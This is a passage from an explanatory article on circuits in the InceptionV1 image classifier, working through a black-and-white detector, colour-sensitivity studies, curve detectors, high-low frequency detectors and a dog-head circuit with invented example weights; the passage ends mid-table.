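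Dark red gets the same 0.2 as pale pink, although most people would call dark red a much purer colour. The toy units measure differences between the channels, which shrink as a colour gets darker, so a dim photograph of a colourful room could register as nearly grey. If the real detector works the same way, it will make mistakes in shadows.

### Where the positive input comes from

The toy detector depends on its bias of 0.5, which has no counterpart in the NOT-OR formula. Without a positive bias, a neuron with only negative weights never fires, because its inputs come from ReLUs and can't be negative.

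Such a neuron couldn't have learned either. While its output is stuck at zero, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the network's error, so training doesn't adjust them. The detector in mixed3a does fire, so it must have a source of positive input.

The neuron's own bias is the obvious candidate. The *Distill* diagrams can't show the bias because the group computes expanded weights from gradients, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Nobody appears to have published the neuron's trained bias, but anyone with a copy of the network could look it up.

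The available evidence is the bias's starting value in a related version of the network. The Caffe file from MIT CSAIL sets every bias it lists in this part of the network to +0.2 before training, both in the bottleneck and in the 5-by-5 branch. It also exempts biases from weight decay, a rule that shrinks each weight slightly at every training step. A detector in that version therefore starts with a positive bias that weight decay doesn't shrink. Training can still move the bias to any value, and the *Distill* group studied a different copy of the network, so a positive bias is plausible but not established.

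Small positive weights could supply the input instead. The finding is about the large weights, and most of the 4,800 expanded weights are presumably small. Suppose 2,000 of them were +0.002 and came from features with an average activation of 0.1. Together they would contribute 0.4, almost as much as the bias in the toy example, and they would be easy to miss in a diagram of the strongest inputs. The neuron would then activate only if the image contained something, such as edges or texture, and lacked colour. *Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on its small weights.

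There is also the bottleneck, whose 16 neurons have biases of their own. Consider two colour inputs, x and y, which reach the detector through two bottleneck neurons. Here are two ways to wire them, again with invented numbers:

| | Wiring A | Wiring B |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck neurons | ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) | ReLU(0.5 − x) and ReLU(0.5 − y) |
| Detector's own weights | −1 and −1 | +1 and +1 |
| Detector's own bias | +0.5 | −0.5 |
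| Expanded weights from x and y | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |

The two wirings produce the same output for every x and y. Both give 0.5 when there is no colour, 0.2 when x is 0.3 and y is 0, and 0 when x is 1. Their expanded weights are also identical.

In wiring A, the bottleneck passes the colours on and the detector subtracts them, which computes NOT(x OR y). In wiring B, each bottleneck neuron fires by default and stops when its colour appears. The detector in wiring B has only positive weights and a negative bias. It adds the bottleneck signals and fires only if they total more than 0.5, which computes (NOT x) AND (NOT y). The two expressions are equivalent by De Morgan's law, but the circuits compute them differently.

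An expanded-weight diagram can't be used to distinguish these two cases because it doesn't show which neuron has the positive bias. "Colour inhibits the detector" is a fair description of both, since more colour never raises the output. InceptionV1 may well use a mixture of the two. Someone could settle the question by reading the detector's 400 weights and 17 biases, its own and those of the 16 bottleneck neurons.

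The detector's response near the edges of the image would offer another clue to its wiring. There, part of the 5-by-5 grid extends past the image, and the network fills the missing positions with zeros. In wiring A, zero means no colour, so a plain coloured image would inhibit the detector less near the edges than in the middle. In wiring B, zero means a default signal is missing, so the detector would respond less to plain grey near the edges.

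### No colour is not the same as a black-and-white photograph

The toy "black-and-white detector" gives 0.5 to black, white and every grey between them. It therefore responds as strongly to a blank card as to a black-and-white portrait, although its name suggests old photographs.

In neuroscience, according to *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), a cell counts as inhibited only if its response falls below its background rate, which is its response to an empty stimulus. The toy detector's background rate is 0.5. By this definition, every sufficiently visible colour inhibits the detector, and no image excites it because none can push its response above 0.5.

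Once feature visualisation has made an image grey all over, no further change can increase the toy detector's activation, so the method could produce any grey image. If a real black-and-white detector consistently produced images with a particular grey texture, that would be evidence of some positive input besides a bias.

At each position, the real neuron also responds only to a patch at most 59 pixels wide, while the image is 224 pixels wide in the Caffe version. A wet road or an overcast sky in an ordinary colour photograph should therefore activate it over part of the image. To recognise a greyscale photograph, a later layer would have to respond only when the detector is active nearly everywhere. Olah and colleagues suggest that black-and-white detectors may help later neurons do this.

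The toy detector can also err in the other direction. An old sepia photograph contains no colours from the original scene, but a typical pixel might be (0.7, 0.6, 0.5). The detector gives that pixel 0.2, the same as pale pink.

Another difference between the toy and the network could matter more. The toy's colour units compare the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, whereas a colour-contrast detector compares neighbouring places. For example, a detector might add up the blueness on its left side and subtract the blueness on its right. On a plain blue wall the two sides cancel and the detector does not respond. If all the inputs to the black-and-white detector were balanced this perfectly, it would treat the blue wall as colourless.

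That seems unlikely, because conv2d2 contains several kinds of colour detector, and Olah and colleagues describe many of the early ones as messy. A contrast detector with slightly uneven sides would still respond a little to plain blue. But the NOT-OR formula equates "colour feature" with "colour", and how well it works on large areas of plain colour depends on how uneven those features are.

### The evidence for the reading

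The main evidence is the weights, which readers can check in the interactive diagram. The names of the inputs are based on feature visualisations and dataset examples. Colour is relatively easy to recognise in such pictures, so a serious mislabelling seems less likely here than for, say, an animal part.

*Visualizing Weights* reports that a small number of factors explains the weights of all nine black-and-white versus colour detectors, which suggests that they share a design. This evidence is limited, because the detectors receive their input through the same 16 bottleneck neurons, which restricts their weights to 16 channel patterns whether or not they share a design.

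Evidence about the detector's behaviour is missing. Olah and colleagues say that the attention they gave individual neurons varied greatly, and that some got only a few minutes. They gave curve detectors their own article, but the black-and-white detector only a short passage and a diagram. Nobody appears to have published a test of this neuron that changes the colours in an image or removes some of the neuron's weights.

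Both tests would be easy to run. For the first, a researcher could remove the colour from ordinary photographs in small steps and record whether the detector's activation rises steadily. Tinting grey photographs with one hue at a time would be even more informative, because it would show whether a single colour is enough to silence the neuron, as the OR requires. In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk made a similar comparison in other networks, looking for units whose average activation changes significantly between colour and greyscale images.

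For the second test, the researcher would set the negative weights from the colour features to zero. If this interpretation is right, the neuron should then fire about as strongly on colourful images as on grey ones. If it still doesn't fire on colourful images, something outside the published circuit must be inhibiting it. The researcher could also keep only the negative colour weights and the biases, to test whether they are enough to distinguish grey images from colourful ones.

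Later work on InceptionV1 has mostly focused on other parts of the network. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) covers mixed4a to mixed4e and doesn't examine this neuron. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, includes the question of whether anyone can write early-vision circuits other than curve detectors by hand. The black-and-white detector would be easy to try, since the toy version takes only five formulas.

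## What later layers do with the detector, and how other studies measure colour

Neurons in mixed3b can combine the absence of colour, detected by black-and-white detectors in mixed3a, with other features. Neuron 208 in mixed3b is the best-documented example. Several groups have measured how networks other than InceptionV1 respond to colour, mostly without examining weights, and their results are a partial check on the account so far.

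### From colour against colour to colour against grey

Before mixed3a, InceptionV1's colour detectors mostly compare one colour with another. From mixed3a on, they often compare a colour with grey instead.

An invented example shows what the second comparison adds. Suppose one detector measures how much bluer the left side of a patch is than the right, where blueness is b − (r + g)/2. Pure blue then scores 1, grey 0 and yellow −1. Another detector measures how much more colourful the left side is than the right, where colourfulness is the highest channel value minus the lowest. Blue and yellow then both score 1, and grey scores 0. Each detector passes its result through a ReLU.

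| Left side | Right side | Blueness detector | Colourfulness detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Yellow | 2 | 0 |
| Blue | Grey | 1 | 1 |
| Grey | Yellow | 1 | 0 |

The blueness detector gives the same output for a blue car beside a grey wall as for a grey car beside a yellow wall. The colourfulness detector distinguishes these two cases but does not detect a border between blue and yellow. A later neuron that receives input from both detectors can distinguish all three cases.

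### A neuron for a colourless centre

Neuron 208 responds to black and white in the centre of its field. *Visualizing Weights* shows the five mixed3a neurons with the strongest weights to it and describes 208 as a combination of black-and-white versus colour detectors. Colour inhibits these detectors, which excite neuron 208, so the expanded weights between conv2d2's colour detectors and neuron 208 are negative at the centre.

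With invented numbers, let a blue detector in conv2d2 have a weight of −0.5 to a black-and-white detector, which in turn has a weight of +0.4 to neuron 208. The expanded weight is

−0.5 × 0.4 = −0.20

and five such routes add up to −1.0. Every route contains exactly one negative weight, so the routes reinforce each other. In the boundary detector mixed3b 345, by contrast, the routes have opposite signs and cancel. Neuron 208 is thus a favourable case for expanded weights.

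The expanded weights still overstate the effect of colour. Suppose the black-and-white detector outputs 0.5 on grey. A blue activation of 1 brings it down to 0, which removes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from neuron 208's input. A blue activation of 2 also removes only 0.2, although the expanded weight implies a loss of 0.4. Along this route, colour can remove only the input that the black-and-white detectors supply to neuron 208. Whether that silences the neuron depends on its bias and its other inputs.

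The *Distill* article shows the 18 strongest expanded weights from conv2d2 in two rows, one for each factor, but its text describes only the centre, not what colour around it does. The signs of the weights are consistent with at least two designs.

If neuron 208 has almost no weight from black-and-white detectors away from the centre, colour there makes little difference. An entirely grey image would then activate it about as strongly as a grey spot on a red background. If the outer weights are negative, say −0.1, colour in the surround has an expanded weight of −0.5 × −0.1 = +0.05, because it inhibits a detector that inhibits neuron 208. The neuron would then respond more strongly to a grey centre surrounded by colour than to an entirely grey image.

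This matters for the larger use that the *Distill* group suggested as a possibility, recognising greyscale photographs. Such photographs may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. A neuron that prefers grey surrounded by colour would help little in recognising them. The group pointed to a later neuron that responds to black-and-white portraits but did not trace a circuit to it from mixed3a.

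### Counting colour neurons

Most other researchers studying colour in convolutional networks show a network chosen images and record which neurons respond, as physiologists do with an animal's visual system.

Engilberge and colleagues measured the colour sensitivity of neurons in AlexNet and VGG-19, two image classifiers from 2012 and 2014. They used about 3,000 photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset and 15,000 from ImageNet, each in colour and in greyscale. A neuron's colour sensitivity is its average activation on the colour versions minus its average on the greyscale ones. They counted a neuron as colour-sensitive if this difference, whether positive or negative, was larger than two standard deviations of the differences in its layer.

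By this rule, about 7.1% of the neurons in every layer of VGG-19 are colour-sensitive, with small variations. The rule probably produces much of that consistency. If the differences in a layer follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 4.6% of the neurons lie beyond two standard deviations, however strongly the layer responds to colour. A layer's average sensitivity doesn't depend on this threshold, and it fell with depth.

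Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, found much higher shares of colour-selective neurons using a different definition. For each neuron in the network VGG-M, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that activated it most and measured how far the colours in this average image departed from the line from black through grey to white. The resulting index is 0 if the colours vary only along that line and 1 if they vary at right angles to it. About 40% of neurons were colour-selective in the first layer, 30% in the second and around 20% in deeper layers.

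The same group found that VGG-M's top guess was wrong for 27.5% of colour photographs and for 51.1% of the same photographs in greyscale. The network relies on colour, although some of the extra errors may occur because greyscale photographs are unlike most of its training images.

In the doctoral thesis *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, Flachot (2022) suggests that the low count by Engilberge and colleagues comes from their choice of images, since their categories included planes and sheep, which have no characteristic colour. That may be part of the reason, but the threshold alone rules out a figure like 40%. When values centre on zero, at most a quarter can lie beyond two standard deviations, whatever the shape of the distribution. The two percentages therefore aren't directly comparable.

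Many neurons that aren't classed as colour neurons also depend on colour. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, generated small patches with an edge between two randomly coloured halves, and tested whether neurons could distinguish them from random noise. They proved that no single weighted sum of pixel values can do this for every combination of colours. A neuron they trained on the task stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, while a network with three filters in a hidden layer reached 99.9%. In a trained VGG-16, the best neurons in the second layer reached 60 to 63%, and those in the third between 87 and 98%, depending on the angle of the edge. An "edge detector" in the first two layers therefore usually detects edges between particular colours.

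### Where a grey detector would hide

A black-and-white detector would score close to zero on the index that Rafegas and colleagues use, because the patches that activate it most are grey. A neuron whose response doesn't depend on colour also scores close to zero, because averaging patches of many different colours produces a greyish image.

*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) examines the convolutional version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It measures a neuron's colour selectivity by taking the 100 ImageNet patches that activate the neuron most and comparing the activations with those for greyscale copies of the same patches. This index would also count a black-and-white detector as insensitive to colour, because removing the colour from a patch that is already grey changes nothing. The share of colour-selective neurons was a little lower than is usual in networks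 trained only to recognise objects.

The comparison by Engilberge and colleagues could find a black-and-white detector, because such a neuron should be more active on the greyscale versions and so have a negative sensitivity. Their histogram for VGG-19's last convolutional layer extends below zero. But the 7.1% includes both neurons that prefer colour and neurons that prefer its absence, so we can't tell from it how many possible grey detectors there are.

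They also showed the colour-sensitive neurons 100 plain images, each filled with a single fully saturated hue. Most neurons responded best to one or two hues. One neuron in the fourth block of layers was active for nearly every hue except one. Others responded to none of the images, which the researchers presume is because plain images contain no shapes or texture. That's plausible, but a black-and-white detector would not respond to these images either. Adding a plain grey image and a textured grey one would help distinguish the two explanations.

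Their paper also left out the visualisation methods then available because the pictures had only a spurious correlation with the colours that activated the neurons in practice. This problem may not affect the later, 2017 version of feature visualisation that the *Distill* group used, but it weakens the assumption that a colour label is safe because colour is easy to see in a picture.

### Hue, depth and coloured edges

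*Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017) uses photographs and synthetic versions of them to describe three kinds of colour representation in a trained network. Some neurons respond to regions of a single colour, and these neurons cover a wider range of hues beyond the first layer. Other neurons, in early layers, respond to edges between opposite colours. In deeper layers, colour becomes entangled with shape, as in neurons that respond to a blue sky around an object.

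Flachot argues that plain coloured images are a poor test for neurons that respond to coloured edges, and that deep neurons need stimuli with the right shapes. So for each neuron in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, he took the training image patch that activated it most, divided the patch into segments by colour, and recoloured one segment at a time without changing the pattern of light and dark.

In the first layer of the VGG networks, most neurons responded best to one hue across their whole patch. By the fourth layer, most of the colour-sensitive neurons were "double opponent", meaning they respond strongly to colour patterns but weakly or not at all to uniform colour. In AlexNet, such neurons were already common in the first layer. The patch is about 10 pixels across in both VGG's fourth layer and AlexNet's first, and Flachot thinks this size is the deciding factor.

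If the same holds in InceptionV1, the black-and-white detector is more likely to miss large areas of plain colour. Its inputs from conv2d2 respond to patches 19 pixels wide, so many of the colour neurons among them could be double opponent. Flachot's thesis doesn't cover InceptionV1, so this remains to be tested.

Deeper neurons had more complicated preferences, with up to three hues in different segments of the patch. Their preferred hues also converged on a single axis from blue to orange. The progression is almost the reverse in macaque monkeys, whose visual system goes from two colour axes in an early relay station to a wide range of hues in the cortex.

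The studies disagree about whether colour matters less in deeper layers. Engilberge and colleagues report a decline, as do Rafegas and colleagues, but Flachot found that colour responsiveness peaked in the last convolutional layer of all three networks. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. A deep neuron that fires on only a few photographs contributes little to an average over thousands, even if colour strongly affects its response to those few. Flachot tested each neuron on recoloured versions of an image patch known to make it fire.

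*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that networks also group hues into categories. Flachot and his co-authors repeatedly retrained the output of an object-recognition network to classify colours, using different training colours each time. The borders between categories kept appearing in the same places.

### Opponency needs a baseline

A neuron that responds to both red and cyan may be comparing the two, or it may just fire for either. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, object that earlier work on "double colour" neurons couldn't distinguish these cases because it looked only at what excites a neuron. They also require evidence of inhibition, so they call a neuron colour opponent if at least one hue raises its response above its response to a black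 image and at least one lowers it below that baseline. Their test images are plain colours at full saturation, one for each degree of the hue circle.

Here is how this test would classify three invented neurons. The grey detector is the four-colour toy from the previous section.

| Neuron | Black | Blue | Yellow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness: ReLU((r + g + b)/3) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Not opponent: every hue excites |
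| Blue against yellow: ReLU(0.5 + b − (r + g)/2) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Opponent |
| Grey detector | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Not opponent: every hue inhibits |

The grey detector is in the same class as the brightness neuron, although they handle colour in nearly opposite ways, because the classification depends only on whether the responses cross the baseline.

Harris and colleagues applied the test to thousands of small networks, most of which they trained on 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. They varied the number of layers and the width of a bottleneck in the second layer, from 32 channels down to one. As the bottleneck narrowed, the share of colour-opponent neurons in it approached 100%, while neurons in the next layer became mostly non-opponent. Most of the colour-opponent neurons were also spatially opponent, meaning that some black-and-white striped patterns excited them and others inhibited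 them.

The evidence doesn't establish a connection between this and InceptionV1, although the inputs to InceptionV1's black-and-white detector do pass through a bottleneck of 16 channels. When the team trained similar networks on ImageNet, opponency still increased in the narrowest bottlenecks, but the division of labour between layers appeared only partially. Those networks also performed poorly, with accuracies between 5% and 20%.

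Their control experiments are good evidence that training on colour matters. When they randomly shuffled the red, green and blue channels of the training images, most of the colour opponency disappeared, but the spatial opponency remained. Networks trained to read house numbers, a task where colour helps little, also had fewer colour-opponent neurons.

The control with untrained networks is less convincing. Networks with standard random starting weights never showed opponency, so Harris and colleagues conclude that all of it is learned. But if the biases start at zero, as they commonly do, a black image produces zero in every layer. ReLU prevents any response from falling below that baseline, so no neuron could count as opponent, whatever its weights. Harris and colleagues also tried random weights with the same mean and variance as the filters of a trained network. These networks showed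 some opponency, but without the organisation across layers.

### From responses to weights

Together, these studies found colour-selective neurons in AlexNet, several VGG networks and CLIP, and opponent neurons in many small networks. The colour inputs to InceptionV1's black-and-white detector are therefore unlikely to be unique to that network, but none of the studies tested whether colour neurons inhibit a grey detector.

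The closest result is Flachot's finding that, for neurons that prefer a colour, the wrong hue tends to lower the response more than removing the colour does. Similarly, whole networks were least accurate when he rotated the hues by about 90 degrees, and they then did worse than on greyscale versions of the same images.

This looks like inhibition by the wrong colour, but two different circuits would produce it. Take a neuron that outputs 1.5 for orange, 0.5 for grey and 0 for blue:

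| | Direct inhibition | Lost excitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.5 | 0 |
| Weight from an orange detector | +1 | +1.5 |
| Weight from a blue detector | −1 | None |
| Weight from a black-and-white detector | None | +1 |
| Output for orange, grey and blue | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 |

Here the orange and blue detectors output 1 for their own colour and 0 otherwise, and the black-and-white detector outputs 0.5 for grey and 0 for either colour. In the direct-inhibition circuit, blue suppresses the neuron through a negative weight. In the other circuit, the neuron has no negative weights, and blue lowers its output by silencing the black-and-white detector, much as colour does with neuron 208. Both circuits produce the same responses to these three colours, but the neuron's weights show which circuit is present.

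Research on human colour vision faces the same difficulty. In the hue cancellation experiment, people cancel the redness of a light by adding green, or its yellowness by adding blue, and researchers use the amounts to infer how the visual system encodes colour. *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments* (2023) repeats the procedure with "identity" networks, which reproduce their input. The networks produced red-green and yellow-blue curves much like the human ones, whether the colours inside them were coded as red, green and blue, as the responses of the eye's three kinds of cone, or as opponent pairs.

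## Circuits in which position matters: curves, frequency edges and dog heads

A curve detector has to take position into account, unlike the black-and-white detector, whose formula lists only colours. The same short strokes can form a curve, a zigzag or a patch of fur, depending on where they are. The weights from an earlier neuron to the curve detector therefore have to be excitatory at some positions in the grid and inhibitory or zero at others.

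### The grid behind a curve detector

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each pair of neurons, and neighbouring positions in the grid are 8 pixels apart in the image. Olah and colleagues found that between an early curve detector and a full one of the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along a curve of that orientation, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. At each point along this curve, a small piece of curve running in the same direction excites the full detector. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve.

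Here is an invented grid from an early arch detector to a full arch detector:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The early detector for upside-down arches gets a second grid, with −0.2 at the five positions where the first grid is positive and 0 elsewhere. Suppose an early detector outputs 1 wherever its own kind of curve passes, and both kinds output 0.4 along a straight line, which half resembles either curve. With no bias, the full detector receives:

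| Image | From arch detectors | From upside-down-arch detectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch along the positive weights | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| The same arch one row lower | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Upside-down arch through the same centre | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Straight line along row 2 | 0.28 | −0.24 | 0.04 |

The detector stops responding if the arch moves by a single row. The second grid nearly eliminates the response to a straight line, which would otherwise be 0.28, about a quarter of the response to the arch. The real detectors also respond only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners in synthetic images, though the balance of inputs behind this may differ from the one in the example.

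In the real grids, the positive weights are often stronger at one end of the curve when the early and full detectors have similar but not identical orientations. This happens because a curve with a radius of 60 pixels changes direction by about 30 degrees across the grid, so a slightly rotated early detector matches one end better than the other.

These expanded weights are approximate, and the account leaves out many small connections. But *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) presents a hand-built copy of the circuit that responds to synthetic curves much as the real neurons do, which suggests that the main pattern captures much of what the neurons do.

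### Rotating the pattern

There are ten curve detectors in mixed3b, and each is roughly a rotated copy of the others. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance. If we rotate an image around a point, the activity at that point moves from one member of the family to another. The weights have a matching symmetry:

weight from a to b = weight from T(a) to T(b)

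Here T(a) is the neuron that detects a rotated version of what neuron a detects, and the positions in the grid rotate too. Rotating everything in the invented arch detector a quarter-turn anticlockwise makes the arch a curve that bulges to the left and moves the main positive weights from row 2 to column 2. These weights now come from the early detector for left-bulging curves.

Olah and colleagues demonstrate this with four detectors 90 degrees apart. Each is excited by the early detector with the same orientation and inhibited by the one with the opposite orientation, and the grids of weights rotate with the curves. They chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the examples show the pattern at its clearest. A square grid maps exactly onto itself only at quarter-turns, so the match at other angles can only be approximate.

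The symmetry greatly reduces the number of grids a person has to study. If ten early detectors fed ten later ones and both families were perfectly regular, the 100 grids would contain only ten different relationships between input and output, and understanding those ten would be enough to understand all 100. The real families are less regular. Finding their members takes a lot of work, and the shared description could hide an exception in one neuron's wiring.

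The curve family also has gaps, where no neuron responds to curves of a certain orientation. Gorton filled several of these gaps by using sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors spread across multiple neurons. One of these neurons, 359, responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's method split it mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature, and the double-curve feature shrank as she increased the sparsity penalty. A rotated weight pattern that seems to be missing from the individual neurons may therefore still exist across a combination of them.

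Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, later tried to find families without relying on people to judge which features look alike. Gorton trained a network to take mixed3b's activity on an image and predict the layer's activity on 32 versions of that image (16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip). Each learned feature included a record of how the layer responds as the image turns. The record repeated after 180 degrees for a line but only after a full turn for a curve. Grouping features by these records produced clusters that largely matched the families people had named. Rotated copies were bound to be grouped together because the similarity measure ignores rotation. The more informative result is that different kinds of feature, such as curves and corners, separated more clearly than with an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

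As a different check, Olah and colleagues trained a new network loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. They didn't tune it, and it classified images very badly, but its mixed3b layer still contained rotating families of curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. The design required the rotated copies, so they prove nothing, but it did not require detectors for curves or fur.

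### Ten detectors or one continuous curve feature

More recently, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the ten neurons are the right units. In *Structuring Sparsity*, they used a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature is a small block of directions instead of a single direction. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation, and its activity moved around a closed loop as the curve turned. They argue that the neurons all take their values from this loop, and that both neurons and sparse-autoencoder features give a fragmented view of it.

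They then split the loop into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times or more per full turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation in the block, or 89% together.

If θ is the angle between two curves, the first harmonic has the form cos θ. It is +1 for curves with the same orientation and −1 for opposite ones, matching the signs of the weights between early and full curve detectors. The second harmonic, cos 2θ, is +1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish an arch from an upside-down arch. Fel and colleagues say that neuron families that repeat after 180 degrees get their input from this second harmonic. That is possible, but the matching periods alone don't show it.

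Some caution is also due because enough harmonics can describe any closed loop. Fel and colleagues therefore added a random baseline, and they report that the real block is far from it. They studied activity rather than weights, so their finding doesn't contradict the wiring of the curve detectors. It suggests that the rotating grids are samples from a smoother rule, in which a weight depends on the angle between two curves.

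### High-low frequency detectors

In the curve circuit, the inputs rotate along with the positions, but in a family of fifteen texture detectors in mixed3a, only the positions rotate. These neurons respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. The *Distill* group calls them high-low frequency detectors because fine texture has a high spatial frequency, meaning that light and dark alternate over short distances.

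Two circuits could give such a neuron its direction. The previous layer might already contain detectors for a change of texture, which the neuron would only need to combine along a line. Or the earlier neurons might respond to fine or coarse texture anywhere, and the arrangement of the weights would determine the direction.

The weights of neuron 110 in mixed3a support the second design. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, most of its inputs from conv2d2 either excite it from the left and inhibit it from the right, or do the reverse. One group of inputs responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and the same two groups appear among the inputs to every detector in the family.

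If H stands for the activity of the fine-texture group and L for that of the coarse-texture group, a simplified detector of this kind computes

output = ReLU(H on the left − H on the right + L on the right − L on the left)

Fine texture on the left (H = 1) and coarse texture on the right (L = 1) give an output of 2. A uniformly fine texture gives 1 − 1 = 0, and a uniformly coarse one also gives 0. Swapping the two textures gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so detecting the opposite transition requires a second detector with the signs reversed.

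The middle weight in each column of the real grids is about twice as large as its neighbours. The article points out that this pattern resembles the Sobel filter, a hand-designed grid that programmers have long used to find changes in brightness.

To test the two groups, the *Distill* researchers applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the weights of six detectors together. Factorising them jointly gives all six the same groups, so only the spatial patterns can differ. This produced a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor. The five largest shares in the high-frequency factor range from 0.93 to 0.55, so no single neuron dominates it. In all six detectors, the two factors have nearly opposite spatial patterns, with one exciting where the other inhibits.

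The factors' names could still be wrong, since a factor might respond to a few particular textures and not to fineness in general, so the researchers measured how both factors responded to synthetic wave patterns of different widths and angles. One factor responded to short waves and the other to long ones, mostly regardless of angle. The high-frequency factor also seems to respond slightly to bright green and magenta, so it isn't purely a texture signal.

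At least one input, neuron 181 in conv2d2, looks like an exception because it already responds to a contrast between textures. Its weights to neuron 70 in mixed3a still follow the high-frequency pattern, rather than the solid stripe of positive weights down the middle of the grid that might be expected under the first design. One possible reason is that neuron 181 responds more strongly to fine texture, but the article leaves this open.

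### From a change of texture to an object's boundary

A change of texture often marks the edge of an object, especially when the object is in focus and the background is blurred, but it can also occur within one object. Some of the strongest responses came from the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal case and its shiny screen, and from the text of a watermark. A boundary detector therefore also needs other evidence, such as edges and changes of colour.

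Among the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries. Others respond to bumps, hourglass shapes or textures. The boundary detectors, including neuron 345, respond largely regardless of which side has the finer texture. Neuron 314, a double boundary detector, also has inhibitory weights from high-low frequency detectors at positions where a boundary would be evidence against the shape it detects.

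Similar high-low frequency detectors exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported that neuroscientists had suggested researchers might be able to use artificial networks to predict that brains have these detectors before anyone found them there.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since found something similar in mice. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes neurons that respond to two-part patterns. One part of the neuron's field responds to a fine texture even when the texture shifts, while the other responds to a coarse pattern in a fixed place. Using a model of the recorded neurons, the researchers screened over a million crops from photographs of birds. The crops that most excited the model neurons were more likely than random crops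 to contain an object's boundary.

The resemblance is striking, but the boundary result comes from a model of the mouse neurons, not the mice themselves. The coarse side may also work differently, since InceptionV1's low-frequency factor responds to coarse waves in general rather than to one fixed pattern. In the University of Göttingen's announcement, Stanford neuroscientist Andreas Tolias contrasts the two-part neurons with the classic cells of the visual cortex, which respond to edges between light and dark.

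### Edges that are dark on either side

The complex Gabor detectors in conv2d1 do something similar with edges between light and dark, since each adds the outputs of a Gabor filter and its negative.

For a vertical edge, let d be the brightness on the right minus the brightness on the left. One filter outputs ReLU(d) and its negative outputs ReLU(−d). Their sum is |d|, the size of the difference without its sign:

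| Edge | d | First filter | Its negative | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark on the left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark on the right | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the information about position is in the weights of the two filters. Conv2d1 has only 1-by-1 grids, so its own weights just add the results at one position.

The same pair also helps when a pattern moves. If a filter matches a set of stripes and the stripes slide sideways by φ, where 360 degrees is one full cycle of light and dark, the weighted sum changes roughly as cos φ. A single filter with a ReLU outputs zero for half of the cycle. Adding the ReLU output of its negative gives |cos φ|, which falls to zero only at 90 and 270 degrees.

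A second pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, fills these gaps. The total is then |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which stays between 1 and about 1.41. Fel and colleagues compare their curve block with the energy model, a classic 1985 account of the visual cortex. This model squares the outputs before adding them, so its total is cos²φ + sin²φ, which is 1 for every φ. The output of InceptionV1's complex Gabor detectors still varies somewhat with the position of the edge.

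### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet's categories include about a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit through four layers that ends in a detector for dog heads facing either way. Over three of these layers, the network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each step has matching neurons in both pathways, and neurons in each pathway inhibit those in the other. Both pathways then excite the same detector.

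Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases", meaning that the network detects each case separately and then responds to either one. A complex Gabor detector does the same with the two kinds of edge. Two edge filters with opposite weights can't both fire at the same position, but a confusing image might activate both head pathways, and the mutual inhibition handles that situation.

Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place, and let k be the strength of the inhibition. One step of the circuit then computes

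left = ReLU(L − kR)

right = ReLU(R − kL)

and the final detector adds the two. With clear evidence of 1 for one direction and 0 for the other, the sum is 1 for any k. The value of k matters when both are 1:

| L | R | No inhibition (k = 0) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
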